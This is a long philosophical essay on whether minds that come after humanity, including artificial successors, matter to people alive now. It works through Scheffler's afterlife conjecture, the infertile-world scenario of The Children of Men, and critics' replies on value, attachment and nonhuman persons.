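# Why Minds That Come After Humanity Might Matter to People Alive Now

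## What it means for future minds to matter to us

A successor mind is a thinking being, usually artificial, that exists after humanity and descends from it, was designed by it or inherits something from it. The members of a machine civilisation that outlasted its builders would be successor minds. In ordinary arguments about artificial intelligence (AI), some people express the hope that such minds will carry on where humans leave off. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of how speakers reason about AI's risks, records four people who argued that machines can carry Earth's life and a human legacy beyond the planet even if biological humans die.

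Much of the philosophy that bears on this hope deals with human successors. Samuel Scheffler, in *The Afterlife* (2012), writes that he does not believe anyone survives death, but he takes it for granted that other people will go on living after him, and he calls that continuation an afterlife. He contends that this collective afterlife matters so much to us that people who knew humanity was about to end would lose confidence in the value of many of their activities. He calls this claim the afterlife conjecture. Whether anything similar holds for minds that are not human depends first on what "matter" means.

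### Three questions

The claim that future minds matter to us can answer any of three questions:

- **Do successor minds matter to people now?** This is a question about attitudes, and one would answer it by looking at what people feel, say and do.
- **Do people have reason to care about them?** Someone can care a great deal about a thing that merits no concern, or feel nothing for a thing that does merit it.
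- **Would it be good if they existed?** A galaxy of contented machines might be a fine thing even if nobody alive today gave it a thought.

Scheffler's conjecture, if true, directly supports only a claim about our attitudes, not our reasons: what matters to us depends on our confidence that others will live on. He uses a thought experiment to argue that we take more than our own confidence to be at stake. In it, someone's work no longer matters to her because humanity is about to end. A powerful being can either restore humanity's future or give her a drug that makes her falsely believe in that future. Scheffler expects that we would not rate the two offers equally. With the drug, her work would seem to matter again, but she would be mistaken to attach importance to it. So we tacitly believe that whether our work is worth caring about depends on whether humanity actually has a future. He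 grants that we may be wrong about this, and that some activities might stay just as valuable even if humanity were about to end.

The Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves points to the same gap in her review of Scheffler's later book, *Why worry about future generations?* (2018). She writes that on the standard utilitarian account, future generations matter, and so they should matter to us. Scheffler points out instead that they already do matter to us. This may help motivate people, but to Greaves he seems to have shifted the question rather than answered it, because a reader who began by asking "why worry about future generations?" can now ask "why love humanity?"

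Her complaint has more force against caring about machines than against caring about descendants. Hardly anyone finds it strange to care about their great-grandchildren, so describing that care already partly defends it. Hope for artificial heirs is not widely accepted in this way, so describing it does not defend it. Scheffler also does not claim that everyone shares the attitudes he describes. His "we" covers himself and whoever agrees, and initially only people who do not expect to survive death. The answer to the question about attitudes may differ from person to person.

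### Valuing a thing and believing it valuable

Scheffler distinguishes valuing something from believing that it is valuable. On his account, someone who values a thing believes it is valuable, but is also susceptible to various emotions about it, disposed to experience those emotions as deserved, and disposed to treat facts about it as reasons for action.

Robbie Kubala (2017), in *Valuing and Believing Valuable*, illustrates the account with opera. A person who values going to the opera believes it is worthwhile. She also thrills at the end of *Götterdämmerung*, is disappointed when bad weather cancels a performance, regards that disappointment as fitting, and gives opera some weight when she plans her week. Many people believe opera is worthwhile without having any of these other responses. Similarly, someone can judge the Icelandic sagas to be great literature and never feel drawn to read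 them. This is not irrational, because a person can judge any number of things valuable but has limited time and feeling to give them.

Kubala thinks a person can also value something without believing it is valuable. In his example, Rafael considers professional sport a waste of time, but while living in Munich during the 2008 European football championship he starts watching matches in pubs and learns about the German players. When Spain scores in the final, he is frustrated and finds his frustration perfectly appropriate, yet he still denies that following football is a worthy pursuit. A defender of Scheffler could reply that Rafael must believe deep down that it is. Kubala answers that the only evidence for this hidden belief would be Rafael's emotions and behaviour, in which case they, and not the belief, explain why he counts as valuing football. That seems right, at least as a warning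 about evidence. Someone may agree that a machine civilisation would be a splendid thing without valuing it at all, or scoff at the idea and still feel a pang at the thought that nothing will think after us.

Scheffler sees something close to a conceptual connection between valuing a thing and wanting it to last. He calls this conservatism about value, a wish to keep the thing itself. Someone who wants an old library preserved would not be satisfied with a better one built on its site. Much of the disagreement about successor minds is over whether they would preserve what people now value or merely be something good in its place.

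### Three kinds of reason

Suppose someone does care about successor minds and wants to say why. The reasons on offer fall into three kinds.

A person has a **self-regarding reason** to care about something when they could benefit from it. For example, a man in his fifties hopes that the young doctor in his village will stay, because he expects to need her.

A **reason of attachment** is based on what a person already loves, values or belongs to. A woman who has sung in the same choir for thirty years wants it to outlive her, and if it disbanded, a better choir in the next town would not console her.

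An **impartial reason** is based on how good an outcome is, regardless of who benefits or how they are related to us. Someone who pays for mosquito nets in a country she will never visit is acting on one.

Impartial reasons get stronger as the number of lives at stake grows. Greaves cites 10^16 as a fairly conservative estimate of how many people are still to come if humanity avoids early extinction. On that estimate, a 0.00001% increase in the chance of imminent extinction would mean a billion fewer lives in expectation, so she can treat it as roughly equivalent to a disaster that kills a tenth of the population. This reasoning doesn't require the beneficiaries to be human. Émile Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, a critical survey of views about extinction, reports estimates of at least 10^58 digital people living in computer simulations across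 the universe. If their lives would be good, each would count from an impartial point of view.

Scheffler's 2018 book relies mainly on attachment. He finds four reasons to care about future generations:

- *love*, meaning love of humanity itself
- *interest*, because the value of much that we do depends on humanity's survival
- *valuation*, because singing, friendship and jokes would vanish along with us
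- *reciprocity*, because they depend on us and, in this odd way, we depend on them

In *Samuel Scheffler, Why Worry About Future Generations?*, Tim Meijers and Angelieke Wolters (2020) doubt that reasons like Scheffler's carry much weight. They ask the reader to imagine an elaborate account of rich countries' non-moral reasons to prevent global poverty. The account might be correct, but it would be trivial beside the badness of poverty itself. The comparison works well for future people who will exist anyway and might suffer, but less well for whether successors should exist at all. In that case nobody is yet in need, and impartial theories face well-known puzzles about how to compare populations. Meijers and Wolters themselves concede that those puzzles don't affect Scheffler's reasons.

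Self-regarding reasons are harder to separate from reasons of attachment than the everyday examples suggest. Scheffler's "reasons of interest" could be classed as either. Meijers and Wolters present them as reasons of self-interest, because it is bad for me if my activities lose their point. Greaves agrees that this is the natural reading but calls it somewhat grotesque, since it makes the fate of quadrillions of people a means to my feeling better about my life as I hang out the laundry. Scheffler rejects this reading, saying that we have an interest in future people's survival partly because they already matter to us. Greaves replies that the reasons of interest then add nothing, because they reduce either to love and valuation or to the utilitarian fact that future people matter.

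Any hope for successor minds is ambiguous in the same way. It may be concern for those minds or for what they would preserve. It may also be a wish to persist, either oneself or through something one counts as part of oneself, after death. A person can sincerely report concern while being moved mostly by the wish to persist.

### The person-affecting view

Whether successors would be good depends on what makes one outcome worse than another, which is disputed. On a **person-affecting view**, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone.

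Torres separates the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. Nearly everyone agrees that the process is bad if it involves suffering or early death. There is less agreement that the state is bad, because once humanity is gone, no one is left for it to be bad for. The philosopher Jan Narveson, who holds a person-affecting form of utilitarianism, concludes that nothing would be bad about everyone freely choosing to have no children, even if the species died out as a result. The nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, who counted total happiness impartially, thought that a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes".

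A person-affecting theorist can still care whether successor minds exist. If none ever do, that is not bad for the successors, but it might be bad for people alive now if their lives go worse because nobody will follow them. On this view, the case for wanting successors must rest on the interests of present people.

### What makes a later being our successor

Not every mind that comes later would count as ours. At least five features could make it so, and they can come apart.

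- **It comes after us.** This is the weakest tie. Unrelated aliens who settled an empty Earth would have it, and few people would call them heirs.
- **Humans made it or are its ancestors.** Scheffler writes in the 2018 book that what matters to us is that the causal and temporal chain of generations should continue. Lawrence Crocker (2021) doubts, in a blog essay, that the links have to be the familiar ones. He argues that Scheffler's own reasons would still apply if the causal connection were very strange.
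- **It shares our values.** People who take part in a tradition, Scheffler observes in his lectures, can think of their successors as people who will share their values, and of themselves as looking after those values for a time.
- **It remembers us.** The philosopher Johann Frick imagines humans who continue as a series of separate generations, each ignorant that any other had ever lived. The species survives, he says, but much of what we mean by "humanity" is lost.
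- **It belongs to our species.** A virus that destroyed the power to reason would leave *Homo sapiens* alive, with no more art, science or complex language.

The last two cases appear in Elizabeth Finneron-Burns's *'Humanity'*. She takes one from Frick, and the virus case is her own. She uses them to show that the word "humanity" covers more than a set of living human bodies. It may instead refer to what humans can do and have done, including their reasoning, their arts and sciences, and their ties to one another. If so, she points out, humanity could continue without any humans. That conclusion helps people who favor artificial successors, but only if one accepts the definition, and someone attached to human beings as such need not accept it. A machine that learned everything it knew from human writing might have four of the five features, but people who agree about all the facts can still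 disagree about how much the missing one matters.

### Beside us, after us, or instead of us

Successors could also stand in three different arrangements to the humans who precede them.

Artificial minds could come after humanity and still live beside humans, just as a child comes after its parents and shares a house with them. In some of the arguments in *Why They Disagree*, AI and biological life coexist and perhaps merge into something larger.

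Successors could also remain after humans die out for other reasons, such as a pandemic or an asteroid. They would not have caused the loss, so the only question is whether their presence makes it less complete. The same study describes a modest version, in which AI-led missions place human knowledge and DNA in space as a time capsule.

Or they could be part of a replacement, the deliberate ending of humanity so that other beings can take its place. Replacement need not involve killing, since a generation could decide to have no children to make room.

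Other minds may take the place of humans whether someone replaces us or we die out for another reason. Writing in Salon (2023), Torres calls the permanent disappearance of our species *terminal extinction*, and calls it *final extinction* if we also leave no successors. Machines that outlived us would prevent final extinction but not terminal extinction. Someone can be glad that something would survive an asteroid that killed us without agreeing that anyone may bring about the same result on purpose.

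Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether humanity would be extinct if the only minds left were emulations, digital copies of human minds running on computers. It would be extinct in the strict biological sense set out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which is that no living members of *Homo sapiens* remain. If Finneron-Burns is right that humanity may consist in capacities and achievements, it might not be. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, raise the question but leave it open because, they say, most present work on preventing extinction would be much the same either way. The question matters more to someone who hopes to live on as an emulation. *Replication Ethics* (2017) separates two doubts about this. An emulation is not necessarily conscious, unless one takes the functionalist view that the right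 pattern of processing is enough for consciousness. And even a conscious emulation of someone's brain might not be that person.

All hopes for artificial successors assume that artificial minds are possible, and some arguments for them also assume that such minds could feel. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts, defines a digital mind as a computer system with a capacity for subjective experience. The impartial argument that vast numbers of digital people could be happy fails without that capacity, because beings that feel nothing cannot be happy. The argument that successors could preserve human knowledge could still hold, since a machine might store and extend what we knew without experiencing anything, though many people would find much less comfort in it.

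## A world in which no one comes after us

In 2012, Scheffler asked an audience at Berkeley how it would affect the rest of your life to learn that you would live a normal lifespan, but that a giant asteroid would destroy the earth thirty days after your death. He calls this the doomsday scenario. He conceded that it leaves out how you found out and whether anyone else knows, and that nobody can check a guess about how they would react, but he offered his own guess anyway.

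Scheffler thinks few people would be indifferent to an asteroid destroying the Earth after their death. The asteroid won't shorten your life and you won't be there to see it, so if it troubles you, you care about something besides your own experiences. Someone might object that what you mind is your own distress, which is an experience. Scheffler answers that the destruction wouldn't distress you unless it already mattered to you. He also thinks few people would weigh the end of joy and friendship against the end of torture and genocide before deciding whether to be sorry. He takes this as a sign that we want something other than the best consequences, whatever those may be. He expects people to be dismayed at the loss of particular people, institutions and ways of life, which fits his view that valuing something nearly always means wanting it to last.

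The news would also change how people live. The afterlife conjecture predicts that many activities would matter less to people, who would see weaker reasons to do them, stop getting excited or frustrated about how they go, and doubt that they are worthwhile.

### The infertile world

In the doomsday scenario, everyone you love who outlives you by a month will die suddenly and violently, and horror at that could explain the whole reaction. So Scheffler turns to *The Children of Men*, a 1992 novel by P. D. James set in 2021, more than twenty-five years after the last recorded human birth. People in the novel can expect ordinary lifespans, and humanity ends when the youngest of them grow old and die.

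If the prospect of an infertile world still appals us, we can't be reacting to the early deaths of our loved ones, because no one dies early. We also can't be grieving for particular people who would have lived later, because no such people can be identified. Scheffler concludes that the end of humanity as such affects us somewhat. He admits that the case doesn't perfectly isolate this effect, because nations and traditions that many people are attached to would also die out sooner.

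In the novel, suicide increases and apathy spreads even to pleasures that have nothing to do with posterity. The British government opens pornography shops to keep people interested in sex, in case fertility returns. People lavish attention on dolls and pets. Theo Faron, the Oxford don who narrates part of the book, still tries to enjoy music, food and wine, but rarely does. Scheffler finds the general picture plausible, though he claims no special authority for it beyond James's having thought seriously about the question.

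Ordinary selfishness and politics may explain some of what Scheffler attributes to the loss of posterity. The philosopher Avram Hiller points out in *Valuing the “Afterlife”* (2023) that James's characters hoard goods because no younger generation will look after them, and that this is part of why their society breaks down. Alfonso Cuarón's 2006 film of the novel ends with a baby's birth, but the factions keep fighting.

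### What would lose its point

Cancer research is his clearest case, and it could lose its point for two reasons. A cure may be generations away, in which case nobody will ever find it. Even if someone found one tomorrow, it would help people for only a short time. Much of science, political activism and building could lose its point for one or both of these reasons.

Scheffler isn't surprised that people give up on goals they can't reach, but he finds it striking that they work cheerfully on a cure they don't expect to live to see. A researcher's work still has a point if she dies before the cure is found, but it would lose that point if no one lived after her.

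Other activities depend on later people less directly. Novelists and historians usually write for an imagined readership, which would soon be gone. Someone who keeps up a tradition is partly trying to hand it on. Someone who works for the future of a nation or a community would know that the effort was going to fail. Scheffler adds that in the doomsday scenario people would probably be less willing to have children, and so would lose everything that goes with raising them.

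Scheffler is less sure that pleasures would lose their value. We think of a good meal, or of coming to understand quantum mechanics, as part of a good life, and perhaps we tacitly think of a life as having a place in a chain of generations. If so, we can't assume that the meal would be as rewarding if the chain were about to end. He presents this as a possibility that James's novel suggests, and his conjecture doesn't require it.

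Some things would still matter. People in severe pain would want it to stop as much as ever. Friendship would probably keep much of its importance and might gain some as a source of comfort, although friends also draw on each other's outside interests, and many of those would have faded. The arrival of later generations would also still matter, since everyone would be upset about its absence.

Games are an odder exception than relief from pain, which keeps its value because it matters so much. A player can still want to put a hotel on her Monopoly square while humanity is dying out. Doing so was already pointless, and that is part of its appeal. Even so, Scheffler wonders whether people would keep playing. A game can be a break from things that really matter, which is hard to get once those things have stopped mattering.

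### Losing confidence and being right to lose it

Scheffler separates three claims about the way in which what matters depends on there being people after us:

- According to the *attitudinal* dependency thesis, many things matter to us only while we are confident that others will live on.
- According to the *evaluative* dependency thesis, those things really are valuable only if others will in fact live on.
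- According to the *justificatory* dependency thesis, we have good reason to attach importance to them only if others will in fact live on.

The afterlife conjecture directly supports only the attitudinal thesis. The example of a drug that induces a false belief in humanity's future is meant to show that we tacitly accept the other two theses as well, though they may still be false. Scheffler thinks it would be implausible to deny them for cancer research, but he sees a case for either view about scholarship. A historian who loses his motivation for a planned study of Bulgarian military history might be making a mistake, or he might have discovered that the study was only ever worth doing as part of a history that continues.

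Susan Wolf, one of four philosophers whose comments appeared with the lectures in the 2013 book *Death and the Afterlife*, thinks he would be making a mistake. According to a review of the book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, Wolf grants that news of our extinction would be disorienting at first, but sees no good reason why people shouldn't eventually "snap out of it". They would still have time to make beautiful things, learn and help each other.

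Travis Timmerman, in *Doomsday Needn't Be So Bad*, takes the same side with a more pointed example. Alice is carving an ice sculpture for a one-night exhibition. Nobody will photograph it, the guests will not discuss it with anyone else, and it will have melted by dawn. Halfway through the carving, she learns that humanity has become infertile. The same people will still see the sculpture and enjoy it as much as she had expected. Timmerman believes she would be mistaken to think less of the project because nobody will carry on the tradition of sculpting, though he allows that reasonable people may have a different intuition.

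He also doubts that most people spend their lives on projects like cancer research. They mostly choose jobs and hobbies that affect people who already exist, and anyone whose work lost its point could take up something else of comparable worth. So the end of humanity need not make most lives worse overall. He still thinks it can be appropriate to lament that end.

Alice's sculpture is a persuasive case against the evaluative thesis in its widest form, because the example rules out every way later people could have affected the work. Few activities are so isolated from later people. The work of a teacher, a novelist or a carpenter building a house benefits people now and later, so it would lose some of its point, but not all, if no one came after us. Timmerman's argument doesn't affect the attitudinal thesis, which could be true even if everyone's reactions were unwarranted.

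### Strangers and our own survival

Scheffler argues that the infertile world reveals a limit to our egoism. Everyone now alive will be dead before very long, and although we all know this, we don't treat it as a catastrophe. People in James's world die no younger than we do. The only difference is that no new people will be born. Yet if the conjecture is right, people would treat that difference as a catastrophe and lose much of their motivation. Scheffler concludes that, in some respects, the arrival of people we don't know, who don't yet have identities, matters more to us than our own survival and the survival of everyone we love.

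Scheffler considers the objection that his readers are just used to the prospect of dying. We grow up knowing that we are mortal, whereas most of James's characters grew up expecting humanity to go on and then lost that expectation. Perhaps children who had always known they were the last generation would not be troubled by it. Scheffler accepts that a sudden change of expectations would itself be distressing, as it would be for people who believed they were immortal and learned otherwise in middle age. But he thinks it at least as likely that children who grew up as the last generation would never have much confidence in the value of their activities. Both views are guesses, and nothing in the lectures settles which is right.

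Another objection is that people would be afraid for themselves. When the youngest grew old, there would be no one to produce food, nurse them or keep them company. Expecting this, they might stop supporting their own elders, who might stop supporting theirs, until everyone alive was worse off. Scheffler sees some merit in this objection but denies that it is the whole explanation. If it were, well-programmed caregiver robots would let people face the end of humanity as calmly as they now face their own deaths, and he does not believe they would. He treats the robots only as equipment, and does not ask here whether anyone could regard a machine as an heir.

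Wolf and another commentator, Harry Frankfurt, object to the word "egoism". Mark Johnston summarises their complaint in his review of the book for Boston Review. If the end of humanity would wreck my ability to value things, then I have a self-regarding reason to hope that it doesn't happen, so my hope is no evidence that I am unselfish. Scheffler replied that the word matters little. He had already said in the lectures that his arguments show how much we depend on later people, not that we are more altruistic than we thought. Johnston adds that this self-regarding reason may cover only the near future. If I need only a few more generations to stay motivated, then I have no self-regarding reason to care about horrible global warming after that, and only benevolence can protect the people who will live through it.

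Johnston also thinks we can explain the contrast between the two catastrophes without supposing that strangers matter more. We learned to love our friends and families knowing they would die, so a death in old age is partly built into the way we love them. We aren't used to thinking of the species as having such a limit, so its end can shock us in a way that a grandmother's death doesn't, even if we care about the grandmother far more.

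He also warns against confusing what matters to us with what has to be in place for anything to matter. Nothing would matter to anyone without the Big Bang, but it would be absurd to conclude that it matters more to us than our children. Scheffler had anticipated a similar objection. He says oxygen is only a causal condition of our caring about things, whereas humanity's survival also matters to us in its own right, and humanity's end would strike us as a *reason* why other things mattered less. This answers the comparison with the Big Bang, but it doesn't establish how much humanity's survival matters in its own right, and without knowing that we can't rank it above anything else.

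#### The missing comparison

Hiller finds a flaw in Scheffler's logic. Present people die both in our world and in James's, but later generations follow them only in ours. Scheffler observes that we regard only James's world as catastrophic and infers that later generations matter more to us than our own survival. But James's characters face both their own deaths and the absence of later generations, and it may be the combination that they find catastrophic.

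Hiller illustrates this with a traveller who crosses a desert with a dozen apples, a dozen oranges and no water. All the fruit together is worth 110 to her. If she loses the apples, what remains is worth 100. If she then loses the oranges too, she dies, which leaves her with 0. The first loss is 10 and the second is 100, but this doesn't show that oranges are ten times as valuable as apples, because the apples would have seemed more valuable if she had lost the oranges first.

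He applies the same reasoning to survival, with invented numbers for how much we might value each world:

| | Later generations come | No one comes after |
|---|---|---|
| Present people live on indefinitely | 11,000 | ? |
| Present people die as usual | 10,000 | 100 |

In the left-hand column, losing our own indefinite survival lowers the value by 1,000. In the bottom row, losing later generations lowers it by 9,900, but that row starts from a world in which we have already lost our own survival. To compare the two losses fairly, we also need the number in the top right, and we can't get that from Scheffler's cases. If it were 10,500, for instance, people who had both goods and had to give one up would rather keep their own lives.

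Hiller suspects that most people would swap our world for one in which they lived on indefinitely and no one came after them, and he suggests asking them directly. He also doubts that we are as calm about death as Scheffler says. Scheffler leaves believers in a personal afterlife out of his "we", and they may believe in it because they would find the alternative unbearable. Hiller notes that economists generally find that people steeply discount the good of future generations, and our treatment of the climate suggests the same. But he allows that shopping habits may be a poor guide to people's deepest values, and that psychologists have evidence of generativity, a concern for later generations that tends to grow as people age.

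One choice in the lectures comes closer to a direct test. You can die sooner and have humanity survive long after you, or live longer as the only human being on earth. Scheffler would take the earlier death without hesitation, but largely because he thinks a life alone would have almost nothing worthwhile in it. Niko Kolodny, who edited the book, suggested a version without the loneliness, in which you live to old age and humanity dies out when you die. If you would still rather die sooner, avoiding solitude can't be the reason.

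Even this choice is between one life and everyone who would ever live afterwards, so a little general goodwill could decide it. Johnston raises this worry about such tests and tries to build a fairer one. In his case, everyone you care about belongs to an infertile tribe that makes up half of humanity. If you save the tribe, humanity will end a few generations after its members die. If you let the tribe perish now, the other half will replenish the population and humanity will last a few generations longer. Johnston doesn't know which he would choose, and he suspects that imaginary cases stop being informative at about the point where they become fair.

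Hiller's argument seems to me to refute the general claim that strangers matter more to us than our own survival. Scheffler can still make the narrower claim that, given that we are going to die anyway, our interest in what we do depends heavily on whether anyone comes after us. This narrower claim bears most directly on successor minds, since the people who hope for them are mortal too.

### Is value a Ponzi scheme?

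Johnston's best-known objection is that Scheffler makes the value of human life work like a Ponzi scheme, which pays its early investors with the money of later ones and so collapses when new investors run out.

Johnston starts from Scheffler's claim that humanity must have a future if things are to matter to us now. Not just any future would do, he argues. If our descendants were going to be docile food for aliens, or spend all their time on reality shows, that would be about as demoralising as having no descendants. So it seems that our lives can have value only if some later people also live lives that have value. The last generation has no one after it, so its lives lack value. The generation before it then has no worthwhile lives to look forward to, so its lives lack value too, and so on back to the first human beings. Since humanity will certainly end some day, it would follow that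 nobody has ever lived a worthwhile life.

Johnston finds this absurd and rejects the claim that led to it. Eating, conversation, music and the company of friends give people a joy that is legitimate whatever happens later. Even the last people might be thankful for what human lives had already contained.

On Scheffler's account, people seem to need humanity to survive for a long and indefinite time after them, but not forever. He discusses Alvy Singer, the boy in Woody Allen's film *Annie Hall* who refuses to do his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. We laugh because the end is billions of years off. If it were due shortly after Alvy's own death, Scheffler thinks, the boy might have a point. Scheffler isn't sure that we have a reason for treating the two cases differently, and suspects that we don't know how to think about billions of years.

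Antti Kauppinen argues in *Flourishing and Finitude* that many of our activities have their full point only if we have a realistic prospect of making a positive difference to later people. Those people don't have to flourish as we do, as long as they can benefit from what we did or carry it on. Each activity also has what he calls a meaning horizon, a number of generations beyond which further ones add nothing to its point. If cancer research is just as worthwhile with 100 generations left to benefit as with 101, then it doesn't matter to the researcher that the world ends after the 101st.

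This stops the regress at its first step. The last generation would lose a great deal, and Kauppinen thinks they would be best off living for the day. But the generation before them could still do things for them, and would lead somewhat better lives as a result. Earlier generations would do better still, until the end was too distant to affect anything they did. John Danaher, a philosopher who later reran the doomsday scenario with artificial successors, reached a similar view in a 2014 essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. Johnston assumes that a lack of value in one generation passes back in full to the one before. Danaher thinks it passes back only in part, so the effect of humanity's end is weaker for each earlier generation.

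The reply succeeds, but it changes what we need from the future. Kauppinen asks the reader to imagine a Reset Event, a natural catastrophe that destroys every trace of human activity and kills everyone except a few babies. Friendly animals raise the babies, whose descendants build new societies and may develop something like science and art, with no link to ours. Kauppinen thinks this prospect would demoralise us about as much as the asteroid, even if these people were very happy, because nothing we did would have made any difference to them. If he is right, we need successors who not only live well but also receive something from us, which a successor that had lost all trace of humanity could not do.

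### Where the dismay comes from

Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews reports a more deflating suggestion from Frankfurt, that our desire for the species to continue may signify little more than that natural selection gave it to us. Scheffler had already discussed explanations of this sort for the wish to have descendants. An evolutionary explanation of parental love, he says, doesn't show that it isn't really love. This is a good defence of the claim that we care about later people, but it doesn't help us decide whether we should.

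Seana Valentine Shiffrin, another of the commentators, called her contribution "Preserving the Valued or Preserving Valuing?" Later people might care deeply about things but about none of the things we care about. That would disappoint someone who wanted her own values to last, but not someone who wanted valuing itself to last. In *Time, Value, and Collective Immortality*, Michael Cholbi (2015) remarks that Scheffler, in his reply to Shiffrin, seems to retreat a little on how fundamental conservatism about value is to our reaction.

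Cholbi argues that the hope for later generations doesn't need Scheffler's picture of valuing. He imagines people who think that only experiences have value, judge actions purely by their consequences, have no special wish to preserve what they now value, and don't care about having a place in the world after their deaths. The prospect of extinction could still distress them. They could feel for the last generation, whose members would see their projects fail and their friends die, and regret that the world will contain less good than it might have.

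He also thinks that Scheffler gives too much weight to the fact that nobody's first reaction is to do sums. Suppose we could keep humanity going only by creating people on a ruined planet, with lives barely worth living. Any reasonable person would consider the quality of those lives before deciding. Valuing something also doesn't always mean wanting to preserve it. Childhood is valuable, but it would be misguided to want to stay a child forever.

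This shows that people with very different outlooks can hope that humanity survives. It gives less support to the afterlife conjecture, which is about people losing confidence in *their own activities*. Cholbi's impartial observer could think extinction a great pity and still enjoy her work and her friends as before. Explaining why her work would lose its point requires some connection between her and the people who come later, which impartial reasons don't provide.

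That connection could take more than one form. Thaddeus Metz (2016), in *Reasons of Meaning to Abhor the End of the Human Race*, takes Scheffler's main idea to be that our lives get meaning from contributing to the good of later people. Many critics have answered that contributing to the good of people alive now would be enough. Metz thinks our attachment to humanity supports Scheffler's conclusion better than anything we contribute to it. The difference would matter if the beings who came after us were not human. A cancer researcher who wanted above all to be useful might be content if other minds used her results, but that would not console someone who was attached to humanity itself.

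## New nonhuman persons arrive as humanity dies out

A researcher who only wanted her results to be useful might not mind who used them. Scheffler considers nonhuman successors in a footnote to his first lecture, just after denying that caregiver robots would reconcile people to the end of humanity. He had been using "people" and "human beings" interchangeably, but many philosophers think a member of another species could in principle be a person, which usually means a being that can reason and is aware of itself. So Scheffler imagines that we know human beings are about to disappear, but also know that a new species of nonhuman person will suddenly emerge on earth as they do. He asks whether this would restore our confidence in the value of our activities.

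He sees three candidates for what we care about:

- *Human beings.* If the newcomers would not restore our confidence, perhaps we need our own species to survive.
- *Persons.* If they would restore it, perhaps persons of any kind will do.
- *People who share our values* and try to carry on our traditions and ways of life. If this is what we care about, our successors need not be human as long as they have our values, and humans who had lost those values would be no comfort.

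Scheffler warns that these are empirical questions about far-fetched circumstances, and extremely hard to answer. His own view doesn't exactly match any of the candidates. He thinks most of us hope that later generations will share our most important values. But we also want human beings to survive even though we know their values will change in ways we can't foresee and wouldn't always welcome, so we must want something besides the survival of our values. Nonhuman persons might console us somewhat, and how much would depend on what they were like and how their history was related to ours. He doubts their arrival would seem as good to us as the survival of our own species.

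This verdict doesn't quite answer Scheffler's original question, because he asked whether the newcomers would restore our confidence in what we do and ends by judging how good their existence would seem. A historian might think the newcomers a poor substitute for humanity and still finish her book, because they will be able to read it. A leukaemia researcher might find his work pointless even if he is delighted that someone will be around, because the newcomers have no blood and can't get the disease. The afterlife conjecture is about confidence, so it might hold only when nobody at all comes after us, even if Scheffler is right that we would prefer humans.

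### A party one had to leave early

Scheffler explains his doubt partly by what he calls a personalized relation to the future. He introduces the idea by asking why so few people hope to outlive everyone they love. Some of the reasons are obvious. We don't want our friends to die young, and if we die first, we are spared the grief of losing them one by one.

He also gives a less obvious reason. If I die while I still have friends, my death interrupts those friendships, and there is, oddly, some comfort in having friendships to interrupt. I can picture the world after my death by imagining that I pick up where I left off, among people who remember me and care about me. That future seems more like a party I had to leave early than a gathering of strangers. If nobody I know outlives me, I can't imagine myself into the future this way.

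Children are a very important way for people to have a place in the future, but Scheffler avoids resting his argument on them because people without children want such a place too, and other relationships and larger groups can provide one. Someone who cares about belonging to a nation or a religious community doesn't know most of its members, and they won't remember her. Still, if it survives, she can think that she would be at home in the world if she were somehow still alive. She need not believe that she will be alive, and the thought may or may not amount to a wish to persist. Groups can also last much longer than any friend.

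Traditions offer people a place in the future through shared values. Scheffler first discussed traditions as a way to preserve what we value when we can no longer look after it ourselves, but he thinks this purpose largely overlaps with that of giving us a place in the future. A tradition needs a community to maintain it, and a community usually holds together because its members value some of the same things. By passing on a tradition, people help create a future in which they would recognise what others cared about.

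The newcomers in the footnote offer none of this, because they appear suddenly, have never met us, and belong to no group or tradition of ours. But most people alive in a thousand years will be strangers to us too. Nobody then will remember us, and many of today's nations and traditions may have disappeared. If human successors are preferable because they give us a personalized relation to the future, their advantage should shrink as the centuries pass.

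Scheffler could reply that humanity is itself a group we belong to. A woman who identifies as human the way others identify as Polish might feel at home wherever there were human beings. That would explain why she prefers humans to the newcomers, but only because she already defines her group by species. Someone who identified with all thinking beings would include the newcomers in the group.

Scheffler introduced the infertile world to show that the end of humanity would appal us even apart from the deaths of people we love. This is also in tension with his claim that the wish for a personalized relation seems to need particular people, groups or traditions to satisfy it. If our concern for humanity goes beyond those attachments, they can't fully explain why we would prefer humans to newcomers. Scheffler says only that they are part of the explanation, and he doesn't say what the rest is.

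### Persons we made and taught

The newcomers are strangers because they appear suddenly, but minds that humans had made, taught and lived with for years need not be. A retired schoolteacher might spend a decade discussing poetry with a machine that will go on running after she dies. If the machine is a person, remembers her and values their friendship, she could picture resuming the conversation as easily as she could with a human friend. Scheffler has human friends and relatives in mind, but his account of how such relationships make the future less alien does not depend on the friends or relatives being human.

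It does depend on the machine's attitude to her. In Scheffler's description, the people who survive us remember us and *care* for us. A machine that stored every word the schoolteacher said but had no regard for her would not give her a place among friends. Whether machines can have such regard is part of the wider dispute about whether they can feel.

Traditions and groups raise fewer difficulties about feeling. A machine that had learned the schoolteacher's language and its poetry could help keep both going, and she could see herself as having passed them on. It is less clear whether the machine would belong to her community. Membership in a group depends partly on acceptance by its other members, and many people might refuse to accept a machine even if it knew the language and poetry well.

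Unrelated newcomers could also become friends, given time. If humanity died out as slowly as it does in James's novel, the youngest people would have decades to teach the newcomers, argue with them and perhaps grow fond of them. By the time the last humans died, they might be leaving a party after all. In Scheffler's case, humanity's end is imminent and the new species appears suddenly, so nobody has time for this. His explanation therefore counts against successors we don't know, human or not, but it doesn't rule out nonhuman successors we have shared our lives with.

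### Five futures

In Scheffler's case, our successors differ from us in species, origins and possibly values all at once. Comparing several futures helps show which of these differences matters. The table shows what each of his three candidates implies about whether a future would contain what we care about.

| | If we care about human beings | If we care about persons | If we care about people who share our values and carry on our traditions |
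|---|---|---|---|
| Humans who share our values | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Humans who don't share them | Yes | Yes | No |
| Machines we made that share them | No | Yes, if the machines are persons | Yes, if the machines are persons |
| Unrelated persons who happen to share them | No | Yes | In part |
| Unrelated persons who don't share them | No | Yes | No |

Sharing our values is different from carrying on our traditions. Persons unrelated to us might love music and hate cruelty as much as we do, but they couldn't continue the tradition of the string quartet without first encountering it. They might find our scores and recordings after we were gone and take it up. Their sharing our values would be enough for someone who wanted only those values to last, but someone who wanted the tradition to last would also have to hope that they found the scores.

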